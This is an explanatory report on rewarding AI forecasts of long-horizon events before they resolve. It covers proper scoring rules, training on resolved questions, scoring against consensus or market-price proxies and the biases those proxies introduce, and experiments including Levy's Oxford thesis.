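# Rewarding AI forecasts of distant outcomes before those outcomes are known

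## Why forecasts about distant outcomes are hard to reward

A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to an event whose outcome is not yet known. Developers now train language models to make such forecasts by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score normally comes from comparing the forecast with what happened. If the event is decades away, nobody can make that comparison in time to use it, so economists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have proposed scoring the forecast against a market price, later forecasts, other forecasters' answers, or related events that happen sooner. With all of these substitutes, it is unclear whether the reward still favours the best estimate of the truth or only a good guess at what others will come to believe.

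A developer might give a language model some recent news about fusion and ask, "Will fusion power plants supply at least 1% of the world's electricity in 2060?" The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability, say 0.30. A scoring program then needs to compare 0.30 with the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) and pass the result to the training algorithm, which changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Typically, the model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm makes the reasoning behind the better-than-average answers more likely and the rest less likely. But the program can't score the fusion forecasts until the question's resolution, the moment its outcome becomes known, which comes in 2061 when the energy statistics for 2060 appear.

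### Proper scoring rules

Even if the outcome were available, the developer would still have to decide how to score a probability against a yes-or-no result, and a careless choice trains the model to misreport. The standard remedy is a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what it believes. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat the score as a penalty and write S(P, Q) for the penalty a forecaster expects if it reports P while believing Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if only P = Q gives the minimum.

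The two most widely used strictly proper rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome y, (p − y)². The logarithmic score is −log of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. The table below shows the penalties a model can expect from four possible reports if its real estimate for fusion is 0.30. The last column uses the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a rule that looks reasonable but is not proper.

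| Report | Expected Brier score | Expected log score | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.300 | infinite | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.250 | 0.765 | 0.34 |
| 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.50 |

Under the first two rules, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. Under plain distance, it does best by answering 0, so a model trained that way would learn to round every forecast to 0 or 1. A forecaster that believes the probability is q and reports p has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term is the uncertainty of the event itself, which no report can remove, and the second is zero only when p = q.

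The two proper rules penalize extreme errors differently. A forecaster that gives a probability of 0 to something that then happens loses 1 point under the Brier score and an unlimited amount under the log score. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can also rank two imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. A proper rule favors the true probability only on average, and a single yes or no is a noisy label for that probability, so training needs a great many questions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) illustrates this noise with the roll of a die.

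### Training on questions that have already resolved

Developers avoid the wait by using questions that have already resolved, but only after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training text ends). They supply only material published before a chosen prediction date and score the answer against the known outcome. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the model can end up repeating a known outcome instead of predicting it. Later information can slip into the evidence supplied with the question, or the outcome can already be in the text on which the developer first trained the model.

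Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. Traders on this prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. For each question, the researchers drew a random date between its opening and scheduled close and gave a 14-billion-parameter model news headlines from before that date. A second set of runs added 100,000 machine-generated questions. They trained the model on each question only once, because on repeated passes it memorised the outcomes. Their best system, which combined seven forecasts per question, reached a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.190 on 1,265 later questions. The untrained model scored 0.215, OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and the market price scored 0.151.

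The proper rule did not by itself prevent that model from making overconfident forecasts, because such a rule determines which forecasts earn the best expected score but does not guarantee that training will produce them. The usual training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, divides the rewards on each question by their spread, which shrinks the heavy penalties for confident mistakes. With this division, the model put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. Without it, the share was 7.9%. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) claims more broadly that reinforcement learning on outcomes should produce calibrated forecasters in principle but degrades calibration in practice. (A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives 30% happen about 30% of the time.) Other groups have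 seen calibration improve, so the details of the algorithm probably matter a good deal.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, built a pipeline that automatically generated questions from a news archive frozen at a given date. The questions were about events expected after that date, and a separate language model with access to later news determined the outcomes. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 of these questions with the log score as reward. On 293 human-written questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, while a model from the same family, seven times its size and without this training, scored 0.211. The gain is large, but the model started out barely better than a forecaster that answers 50% to every question, which scores 0.25.

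In March 2026 the forecasting company Mantic described training a bigger model in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. Mantic's software researched about 10,000 questions in advance, and Mantic then trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to forecast from the results. On Metaculus's scale, where a constant 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Without the research and Mantic's forecasting tools, it gained 3 points instead of 7. Mantic chose the Brier score because it made training more stable than the log score did. The reason may be that the Brier score's penalty is bounded, which makes updates less erratic.

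In that work the evidence was fixed before training began. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, October 2026) makes the search for evidence part of training. The model runs its own web searches, reads pages and fetches price series, while filters remove anything published after the prediction date. The Brier reward then trains both the searching and the final forecast. The team trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (35 billion parameters, 3 billion used at a time) on 2,113 Polymarket questions. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. On 265 test questions its Brier score was 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, and both are slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. The questions were deliberately hard, since the team had dropped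 any that were nearly settled according to the market price, but that price, which was hidden from the models, still scored 0.189.

### How AI forecasters compare with the best people

Tests on old questions are easy to contaminate, and *AI forecasting in 2026* explains why Metaculus distrusts claims of superhuman forecasting based on such tests. Live tournaments are better evidence. On 1 December, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance easily explains (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. People still took the top four individual places.

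Other comparisons support the same conclusion but are more open to dispute. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss their forecasts and update them. The institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the market prices they were shown. Still, it is hard to dispute that AI systems are gaining on the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among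 the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) changed his mind in August, when a bot was at the top of the Metaculus Cup, after writing a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

Training on outcomes works, at least at the horizons where anyone has tried it, which are all short. The *Future-as-Label* questions ran from days to several weeks, and those of Afifi and colleagues ran from 7 to 90 days. In Metaculus's spring tournament against its professionals, every scored question resolved between January and May 2026.

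### What breaks at a horizon of decades

Delay is the obvious problem, even for forecasts that resolve much sooner than 2060. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop on live questions: the system stores the model's forecasts in the evening, looks up the answers the next evening and then updates the weights. Even with events due within a day, 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable answer on time, and the system discarded them. A developer could store the fusion forecast in the same way and wait until 2061, but by then the model that made it would be long obsolete. As some indication of how fast models are replaced, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports a Brier score of 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, and a better score of 0.102 for a version of Grok run a year later. The stored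 question would still be useful in 2061, but for training a later model to make forecasts about the 2090s.

Old questions, such as one asked in 1990 about 2020, can have long horizons and known answers, but current models have those answers in their training text. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), two GPT-6 models saw only the question, event and end date of Polymarket contracts. They reported knowing how most of the contracts in the test period had resolved, and were right in 97.9% and 98.8% of those cases. Resolved questions therefore become unusable for training as new models come out with the answers in their training text. A question whose answer the model has not seen must also open after the model's knowledge cutoff and resolve before training, which limits its horizon. If the model's text ends eighteen months ago, the horizon can be at most eighteen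 months, unless someone trains a model on old text alone.

Questions about a distant year also provide few independent outcomes. A developer could write a thousand questions about 2060, on fusion, populations, wars, sea levels and incomes, but many of the answers would depend on the same few facts, such as how fast the world economy grew before then. If the scores on n questions all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent scores. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand questions are about as informative as ten independent ones, and so are a million. Short-term questions have correlated outcomes too, but a developer can score a new batch every month, whereas there is only one 2060 to score forecasts against.

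The remaining hope is that skill learned on short-term questions carries over to distant ones. Some of it should, such as weighing sources and keeping probabilities consistent, but other parts look specific to the short run. In Mantic's test, a forecaster that answered 18.8% to everything, the rate at which comparable questions had resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3, nearly half of the trained model's 45.8. Nobody has a comparable rate for events 35 years out. Metaculus also prompts its own bots to lean towards the status quo because the world mostly changes slowly, which is sound advice for questions about next month but much weaker for questions about electricity generation in 2060. Direct evidence on carry-over is scarce even for people. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores a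 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast long-term risks to humanity, but by mid-2025 it had only 38 near-term questions to score.

### Improving ability and eliciting belief

A reward can make a model better at forecasting, and it can get a model to report the estimate it already has. Waghmare and Ziegel describe both uses of proper scoring rules. Statisticians minimise a score over data to fit a model, and economists pay people by the same score to learn what they believe.

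A bad answer of 0.30 to the fusion question could have either cause. Perhaps the model's training never taught it to judge how fast energy technologies spread. Or perhaps the weights already contain what is needed for a good estimate, say 0.05, but the model answers 0.30 because earlier training favoured hopeful-sounding answers about technology.

When outcomes are available, the developer does not have to know whether a forecast is wrong because of ignorance or misreporting. If events of a certain kind happen with frequency r, the expected Brier score for a forecast p is r(1 − r) + (p − r)², so training pushes p towards r in either case. Without outcomes, improving the model's forecasting skill and getting it to report its real estimate become separate problems. Suppose a contract promises a human energy expert a payment in 2061 based on her Brier score. If she trusts the payer and cares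 about money in 2061, she has every reason to state her real estimate now, but the contract teaches her nothing in the meantime. Training has no equivalent of this promise, since the algorithm uses only scores that already exist. Training on thousands of short-range questions builds skill, but it never scores an answer about 2060, so it does nothing directly to change a model that tries hard only on short-range questions.

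Training a model towards any substitute for the outcome can likewise improve or worsen its forecasts. A market price for the fusion question might reflect engineering knowledge that the model lacks, and training towards that price would then improve the model's forecasts. If the model's own estimate was better than the price, the same training would teach it to report a less accurate forecast than it could have given.

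## What a model learns when it is scored against a stand-in for the outcome

A forecaster scored against a stand-in, such as a market price or a panel's median, usually does best by reporting the value it expects the stand-in to have on average. That value equals the probability of the event only under certain conditions. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) worked out those conditions for forecasts that nobody can check in time. One of their examples was whether people will have travelled to Mars by 2030. They doubted that forecasters would wait until then for payment, or trust the system to still exist.

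### Unbiased stand-ins

The main scoring rule replaces the outcome in the Brier score with the stand-in, then subtracts the result from 1 so that higher is better. For a report r and a stand-in C, the score is 1 − (r − C)².

The forecaster doesn't know C in advance, but suppose that on its evidence C averages m. To find the best report, write r − C as (r − m) + (m − C), square it and take the expected value. The cross term, 2(r − m)(m − C), averages zero because C averages m. This leaves

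expected score = 1 − (r − m)² − Var(C),

where Var(C) is the variance of the stand-in, which the report cannot affect. The expected score is therefore highest at r = m and nowhere else. If the probability of the event is q, reporting q is the best policy exactly when m = q. Witkowski and colleagues call a stand-in unbiased if this holds for every q, and their theorem is that the rule is strictly proper if and only if the stand-in is unbiased.

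An unbiased stand-in can be far from the true probability on any particular question. If an event has a probability of 0.30, a stand-in that is 0.10 half the time and 0.50 the other half is unbiased. The outcome is also unbiased, since it is 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, so ordinary scoring is a special case of proxy scoring. But the outcome is noisier, with a variance of 0.21 compared with 0.04 for the stand-in. A developer with an unbiased, low-noise stand-in could therefore train on fewer questions than with real outcomes.

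The result depends on scoring by the squared difference. Under plain distance, |r − C|, the best report is the median of the stand-in's possible values, not their average. Witkowski and colleagues point out that such a rule is also proper if the stand-in's median equals the true probability, but the median of a 0-or-1 outcome almost never does.

### A test on geopolitical forecasts

Witkowski and colleagues tested their rule on data from the Good Judgment Project, which supplied the US intelligence community with forecasts of geopolitical events. The questions opened in or after August 2013 and were due to close by June 2014. For each question, they averaged each forecaster's predictions from the first seven days, which gave 5,728 forecasts by 426 people on 98 questions.

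The stand-in was the average forecast on each question, pushed away from 50%. If the average is a, the stand-in is a² / (a² + (1 − a)²), so an average of 0.70 becomes 0.84. The adjustment accounts for forecasters having different evidence. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 80% of the time or one that lands heads 20% of the time. Two people each flip it once in private and see heads. Each should give a 68% chance of heads on the next flip, but someone who knew about both flips should give 76%.

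They then checked whether scores against this stand-in could identify the better of two forecasters. For each of the 210 pairs with at least 60 questions in common, they drew 30 of those questions at random and used the real outcomes to pick a winner. They picked a winner again on a separate set of up to 30 questions, once using the outcomes and once using the stand-in. When the second set had 30 questions, the pick based on outcomes matched the original winner 71% of the time and the pick based on the stand-in matched it 65% of the time.

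Luck also affects which forecaster scores better on 30 questions. If outcome scores on one set identify the better forecaster with probability c, two independent sets pick the same forecaster with probability c² + (1 − c)². An agreement rate of 0.71 implies that c is about 0.82. The same reasoning gives 0.73 for the stand-in. Witkowski and colleagues describe this as around 89% of what outcome scoring achieves, but that comparison is generous because a coin toss would be right half the time. Measured from that 50% baseline, the stand-in kept about 72% of outcome scoring's advantage.

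With four questions or fewer, the stand-in did slightly better than the outcomes, presumably because it is less noisy. With more questions it fell behind and seemed to be levelling off below the outcome-based method, which suggests some bias. But applying the stand-in to the same questions whose outcomes later determined the winner raised agreement to 71%, as good as using outcomes from 30 other questions. This last comparison is the most relevant for deciding which forecasts to trust on open questions.

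The test is limited as evidence about questions decades away. All its questions were short-term, and nobody paid the forecasters according to the stand-in, so it is unclear how they would have responded to such payment. Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge that an average of forecasts will be slightly biased in practice, but note that forecasters would have to know the bias to exploit it, which is perhaps unlikely. This is less reassuring for a language model, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including exploiting a consistent bias in the stand-in that nobody has noticed.

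### The gap between consensus and truth

The worry that such schemes train a model to predict consensus, not truth, has an exact form. Let q be the probability of the event on the model's evidence, and let C be the consensus on the date of scoring. The best-paid report is then

expected C = q + predictable gap.

The gap has two sources. One is a foreseeable bias: the group may regularly misjudge the evidence it has, for example because its members are guessing at one another's expectations instead of at the event. The other is evidence that the model has and the consensus will not have absorbed by the date of scoring. To separate them, let p be the probability that a perfect reasoner would reach from the evidence available to the group on that date. Then

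gap = expected (C − p) + (expected p − q),

where the first term measures the bias and the second the missing evidence. All these expectations are taken on the model's present evidence, so mistakes that the model cannot foresee do not add to the gap. They only make the score noisier. A consensus that is often wrong, but in unpredictable directions, can therefore be a perfectly good stand-in.

The two sources can also cancel out, but in general an honest forecaster's expected score is worse by the square of the gap. A gap of 0.05 worsens the score by only 0.0025 per question, though over many questions even a difference this small may affect training.

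Suppose the model's evidence implies a probability of 0.80 for an event, and the consensus is currently 0.40. There is a 0.3 chance that the evidence becomes widely known before the scoring date, which would raise the consensus to 0.80. Otherwise the consensus will stay at 0.40. The expected consensus is 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.52, so the gap is 0.52 − 0.80 = −0.28. The table shows the expected Brier scores for three reported probabilities, where lower is better.

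| Report | Expected Brier score against later consensus | Expected Brier score against the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (current consensus) | 0.048 | 0.320 |
| 0.52 (expected consensus) | 0.034 | 0.238 |
| 0.80 (honest estimate) | 0.112 | 0.160 |

The honest report scores worst against the later consensus, even worse than copying the current one. The report that scores best on average is 0.52, even though the later consensus will be either 0.40 or 0.80. If the score were based on plain distance, the best report would be 0.40, and the model would have no reason to use its evidence.

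Everyone in this example can be rational. People without the model's evidence may think that news is about as likely to lower their estimate as to raise it, and 0.40 may be the right estimate given what they know.

Training towards 0.52 would still teach the model something, because it has to understand the evidence to know that the consensus may rise. The target of 0.52 is also closer to 0.80 than the current consensus of 0.40 is. A user who knew the current consensus and the 0.3 chance of the evidence becoming known could recover the honest estimate, since (0.52 − 0.7 × 0.40) / 0.3 = 0.80. But if the user mistakenly thought that chance was 0.5, the same calculation would give 0.64. For a question about 2060, probably no one would know the chance precisely.

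### When the gap disappears

A rational forecaster cannot expect to change its mind in a particular direction. If it expected to believe 0.60 tomorrow, it would already have reason to believe 0.60 today. This is the martingale property, which Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, write as

E[π(t+1) | π(0), …, π(t)] = π(t),

where π(t) is the forecaster's probability at time t. For example, somebody waiting for two tosses of a fair coin gives 25% to two heads. After the first toss, this becomes either 50% or 0%, with equal chances, and the average is still 25%.

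The property concerns one forecaster's own beliefs, but it extends to a later forecaster who has all the model's evidence and updates correctly from the same starting assumptions. Both parts of the gap are then zero, because there is no missing evidence and no bias. The later forecaster may well have more evidence than the model. In the example above, new evidence might move the later forecast to 0.95 with probability 0.75 or to 0.35 with probability 0.25, but the average is still 0.80, so the model does best by reporting 0.80.

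Forecasters who start from different assumptions are a harder case. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, study two people, Anne and Bob, who know that they disagree and are about to see the same evidence. They prove that for a yes-or-no event, Anne expects Bob's later probability to lie between his present one and hers, and closer to hers the more informative the evidence is. In the simplest (linear) case, she expects

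(1 − α) × Bob's probability + α × Anne's probability,

where α runs from 0 for useless evidence to 1 for evidence that settles the matter. With Bob at 0.40, Anne at 0.80 and α = 0.3, this is again 0.52. Bob, however, expects Anne to move towards him by the same logic. A model's expectation that the consensus will come round to its view is therefore no sign that its view is correct.

Real people's forecasts don't always have the martingale property. Augenblick and Rabin test for it by comparing how much a forecaster's probabilities move (the sum of the squared changes) with how much the forecaster's uncertainty falls, measuring uncertainty as π(1 − π) for a probability π. For a rational forecaster, the two are equal on average. Among more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, movement was 20% higher than the fall in uncertainty. Movement is higher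 when beliefs tend to drift back towards 50%, so a model scored against these people's later forecasts could score better by moving its own answers towards 50%.

The two quantities compared in the same test were close to equal for sports-betting prices on the exchange Betfair, after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise. This is encouraging for markets, but the test only detects drift towards or away from 50%. Augenblick and Rabin note that a forecaster who always moved from 50% to 75% would pass.

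Language models seem to err in the opposite direction. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had a separate model read the reasoning of systems such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 and rate the probability implied at the start and at the end. They then fitted the line

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × initial belief.

The martingale property implies that β₁ is zero. Estimates of β₁ were positive in most of the settings tested, which included forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. The models tended to become more convinced of whatever they had initially favoured, and where outcomes were available, a higher β₁ was associated with worse Brier scores. The measurements depend on one model's reading of another model's text, and newer systems may behave differently. But *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models violated the martingale property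 on simple synthetic data, where there is less room for misreading. A language model's later forecast therefore can't be assumed to be unbiased.

The gap also depends on the date of scoring. At resolution, the consensus becomes the outcome, so the gap is zero whatever the group believed before. Evidence pushes toward the outcome on average, though particular pieces of evidence can mislead. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove that if an event is going to happen, new evidence never lowers a rational observer's expected probability for it, and raises it if the evidence is at all informative.

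In the example, if the chance that the consensus has absorbed the model's evidence rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and then 0.9, the highest-scoring report rises from 0.52 to 0.64 and then 0.76. The developer therefore has to choose between a smaller gap and a shorter wait. The necessary wait depends on how quickly the evidence spreads. If the model's advantage is a published engineering study that few people have read, a year may be enough. If it is a better understanding of how energy technologies spread, the consensus on fusion in 2060 might not reflect it until the 2050s.

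### The Mathematical Olympiad forecast

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts in the relevant field 8.6%.

Imagine that a developer in 2022 had two models, one reporting 2.3% and the other 50%. An answer of 50% was not absurd at the time. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a post from early 2022, the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI gold medal by 2025 at about 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, put it at 16% or more. In the comments, one person gave 30%, and another reported having bet the price on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, down from 58% to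 40%. The table shows each model's Brier loss against each of these stand-ins and against the outcome. The questions were similar, but their terms differed.

| Scored against | Loss for reporting 2.3% | Loss for reporting 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (2.3%) | 0.000 | 0.228 |
| Domain experts (8.6%) | 0.004 | 0.171 |
| Manifold price after the bet (40%) | 0.142 | 0.010 |
| The outcome (yes) | 0.955 | 0.250 |

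The model reporting 2.3% gets a perfect score against the superforecasters' forecast, while the other model appears badly wrong. When both are scored against the outcome, the first model's loss is nearly four times the other's. The choice of panel matters as much as the choice to use one, since scoring against the Manifold price would have ranked the two models correctly.

Events with a probability of 2.3% sometimes happen, so one surprise does not prove that 2.3% was a bad forecast. But the superforecasters also gave only 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that AI systems achieved on three other tests, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, while the experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. All four results probably reflect the same surprise about the speed of AI progress, so they are weaker evidence than four independent misses. Still, they are what one would expect if the panel had a bias on this subject.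 If it did, a model trained to match the panel on many AI questions would have learned that bias along with whatever the panel got right.

A developer also could not have removed the bias by assuming that forecasters underestimate new technology in general. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the same tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

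Waiting for a later consensus might not have helped much either, because in this case much of the gap between the consensus and the outcome closed only when the result became known. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) notes that prediction markets had still priced a gold medal that year as unlikely. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold. According to a later comment on Christiano's post, the Manifold price was 93% after OpenAI's announcement.

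### Correcting a biased stand-in

A developer who knows a stand-in's error rates can correct the score for them. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) does this for a yes-or-no reference answer that is sometimes wrong. Suppose the answer is "no" in 20% of the cases in which the event will happen, and "yes" in 10% of the cases in which it won't. For the Brier score, the paper's correction has the same effect on incentives as replacing the label 1 (yes) with 1.286 and the label 0 (no) with −0.143. When the event will happen, the average label is then 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1. When it won't, the average is 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. The corrected label is therefore unbiased, though noisier, and an honest report again earns the best expected score.

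The error rates are hard to find without outcomes. Liu and colleagues estimate them from the forecasters' reports on many similar questions, and need to know in advance only which answer is more common. On 14 datasets of human forecasts, their scores reflected true accuracy better than those of other methods that don't use outcomes. But the estimate depends on forecasters' errors being independent given the outcome. If forecasters share a mistake, as they seem to have done about AI progress in 2022, their agreement makes the error rates look lower than they are.

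## Scoring forecasts against current market prices

If people are betting on an event, a developer can score a forecast against the current betting price. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if people land on Mars by 2030 trades at 12 cents. The developer treats 0.12 as the answer, and a model that forecasts 0.30 immediately gets a Brier penalty of (0.30 − 0.12)² = 0.032. A price used this way before the outcome is known is called an interim price.

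### How a price becomes a training label

The developer chooses open contracts and records each one's price, along with the news available at that moment. The price can be the last trade price or the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer. These are usually close in a busy market but can differ by several cents in a thin one.

The model then receives the question, the rules for settling it and the news, but not the price. Training proceeds as it would with outcomes, except that the scoring program compares each answer r with the price C. Under the Brier score, the penalty is (r − C)². The equivalent for the log score is the cross-entropy,

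−C log r − (1 − C) log(1 − r),

which is the average log penalty for reporting r if the event has probability C. Both penalties are lowest at r = C. The lowest possible cross-entropy isn't zero, however. It is 0.693 for a price of 0.50 and 0.325 for a price of 0.10.

The attraction, apart from speed, is that a price is much less noisy than a single outcome. Suppose the true probability is p and the price is off by b. As an estimate of p, the price has a squared error of b². The average of n outcomes from comparable events, each with probability p, has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/n. The two are equal when

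n = p(1 − p) / b².

For an event with a probability of 0.50, a price that is wrong by 5 percentage points is therefore as good a label as the average of 100 comparable outcomes. The table shows the equivalent number of outcomes for other cases.

| True probability | Price off by 0.02 | Price off by 0.05 | Price off by 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 625 | 100 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 400 | 64 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 119 | 19 | 5 |

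By these numbers, prices work better than outcomes when questions are scarce. Noise in the outcomes shrinks as the developer collects more of them, but a bias that all the prices share remains however many prices there are. With 10,000 comparable outcomes at p = 0.50, the price would have to be within half a percentage point to do as well as the outcomes. In practice, a training set of 10,000 questions contains few that closely resemble any particular one. As with any stand-in, errors that a model can predict from the question do the lasting damage, since the rest act like noise.

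For a question about 2060, the developer's choice is between a possibly biased label and no label at all.

### Levy's experiments at Oxford

The most direct test of prices as training labels is *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis by Amit Levy. Levy first tested how much noisy labels hurt training, using school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. Levy trained one copy of a small model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, on the correct answers. For a second copy, Levy treated each answer as a percentage and randomly replaced it with 100 or 0, so that an answer of 70 became 100 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. Levy rewarded a third copy only for writing its answer in the right format.

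After 512 problems, the first copy gave the correct answer about 75% of the time and the format-only copy about 67.5%. The copy with random labels averaged about 65% over repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. It had learned nothing useful from its labels, and the noise may have reduced its accuracy. Levy's first two runs had given opposite impressions because their random draws differed.

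This result supports using low-noise labels, at least for a small model and a few hundred questions. However, the correct answers in this experiment correspond to an unbiased market price, so it measures the benefit of removing noise but not the harm from bias in real prices.

For the main experiment, Levy used the 512 yes-or-no questions with the highest trading volume on Polymarket. Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro, an AI system with web access, summarised the relevant news. Levy trained Qwen models of three sizes to match the current prices, going through the questions once and using the last 128 for validation. The table gives the average cross-entropy against the market price, where lower is better. The last row comes from the formula, which gives a 50% forecast a cross-entropy of 0.693 whatever the price.

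| Forecaster | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.661 | 0.415 ± 0.120 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.975 | 0.305 ± 0.007 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.995 | 0.406 ± 0.275 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 ± 0.10 | – |
| Always 50% | 0.693 | – |

After training, all three Qwen models scored better than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the 7B results vary so much that the 7B model's lead could be luck. Neither Claude nor the untrained Qwen models were hard to beat. Claude did only slightly better than answering 50% to every question, and the untrained Qwen models did worse than that. Some of the improvement from training could have come from learning the typical price. If the prices averaged 0.10, for example, a model that answered 10% to every question would score 0.325, about as well as the best of the trained models. The thesis doesn't include such a baseline.

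Larger models did not end up with better scores, which Levy attributes to the limited information in the summaries. With longer summaries, Claude improved considerably more than the trained models did. The summaries also contained errors. One wrongly implied that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had broken down before a July 2025 deadline, and a trained model answered 100% when the contract was trading at 0.6%.

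Most importantly, Levy measured success against the same kind of price that supplied the training labels. The results show that the trained models agreed with the market more than Claude did, not that they were more accurate. Claude's score would have suffered if it had correctly disagreed with a market price. Agreement is still some evidence of accuracy, because prices on busy markets are good forecasts. In the outcome-based studies by Turtel and colleagues and by Afifi and colleagues, the market price beat every model tested. But finding out whether Levy's models had become better forecasters would require scoring them against outcomes.

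Levy also tried training on outcomes, using resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus. The models could look up Wikipedia articles, but only in versions from before the prediction date. They consistently ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy blames the noise in the outcomes, but the price experiment also used different questions and a different source of information. Turtel and colleagues had more success with outcomes, so training on them does not always fail.

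In a note dated 25 October 2026, Levy regretted two choices. The first was keeping the step that divides rewards by their spread, which other researchers had found to cause overconfidence. Levy believes this weakens the outcome-based results. The second was not separating the training and validation questions by date, so contracts on the same event with different deadlines could have appeared in both sets. Levy's later experience suggests that this makes little difference.

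The note also reports that 8 of the 1,024 news summaries (two for each of the 512 questions, at different levels of detail) contained the market price or a figure close to it. Four of these were in the main experiment, and Levy calculates that they could change the gap between two models by at most 0.039, averaged over all 512 questions. If all four were among the 128 validation questions, the limit would be 0.156, which is still less than the trained models' average leads over Claude.

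### When a price equals a belief

Reading a price of 0.60 as a 60% probability relies on an assumption about how people trade. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) reviews the dispute over this assumption. Manski showed in 2006 that if traders disagree and care only about their expected winnings, the price determines only a range for their average belief.

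To see why, suppose that all traders have the same amount of money and spend it all on whichever side they think is underpriced. Each "yes" contract needs a matching "no" contract. If a share s of the traders think the price π is too low, the number of "yes" contracts they can buy is proportional to s/π. The number of "no" contracts the others can buy is proportional to (1 − s)/(1 − π). The two numbers match only when s = π, so the price equals the share of traders who think it is too low.

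At a price of 0.60, then, 60% of the traders believe the probability is above 0.60 and 40% believe it is below. The average belief can still vary widely at that price. If the first group believes the probability is 0.61 and the second believes it is 0.05, the average is 0.39. If they believe 0.95 and 0.55, the average is 0.79.

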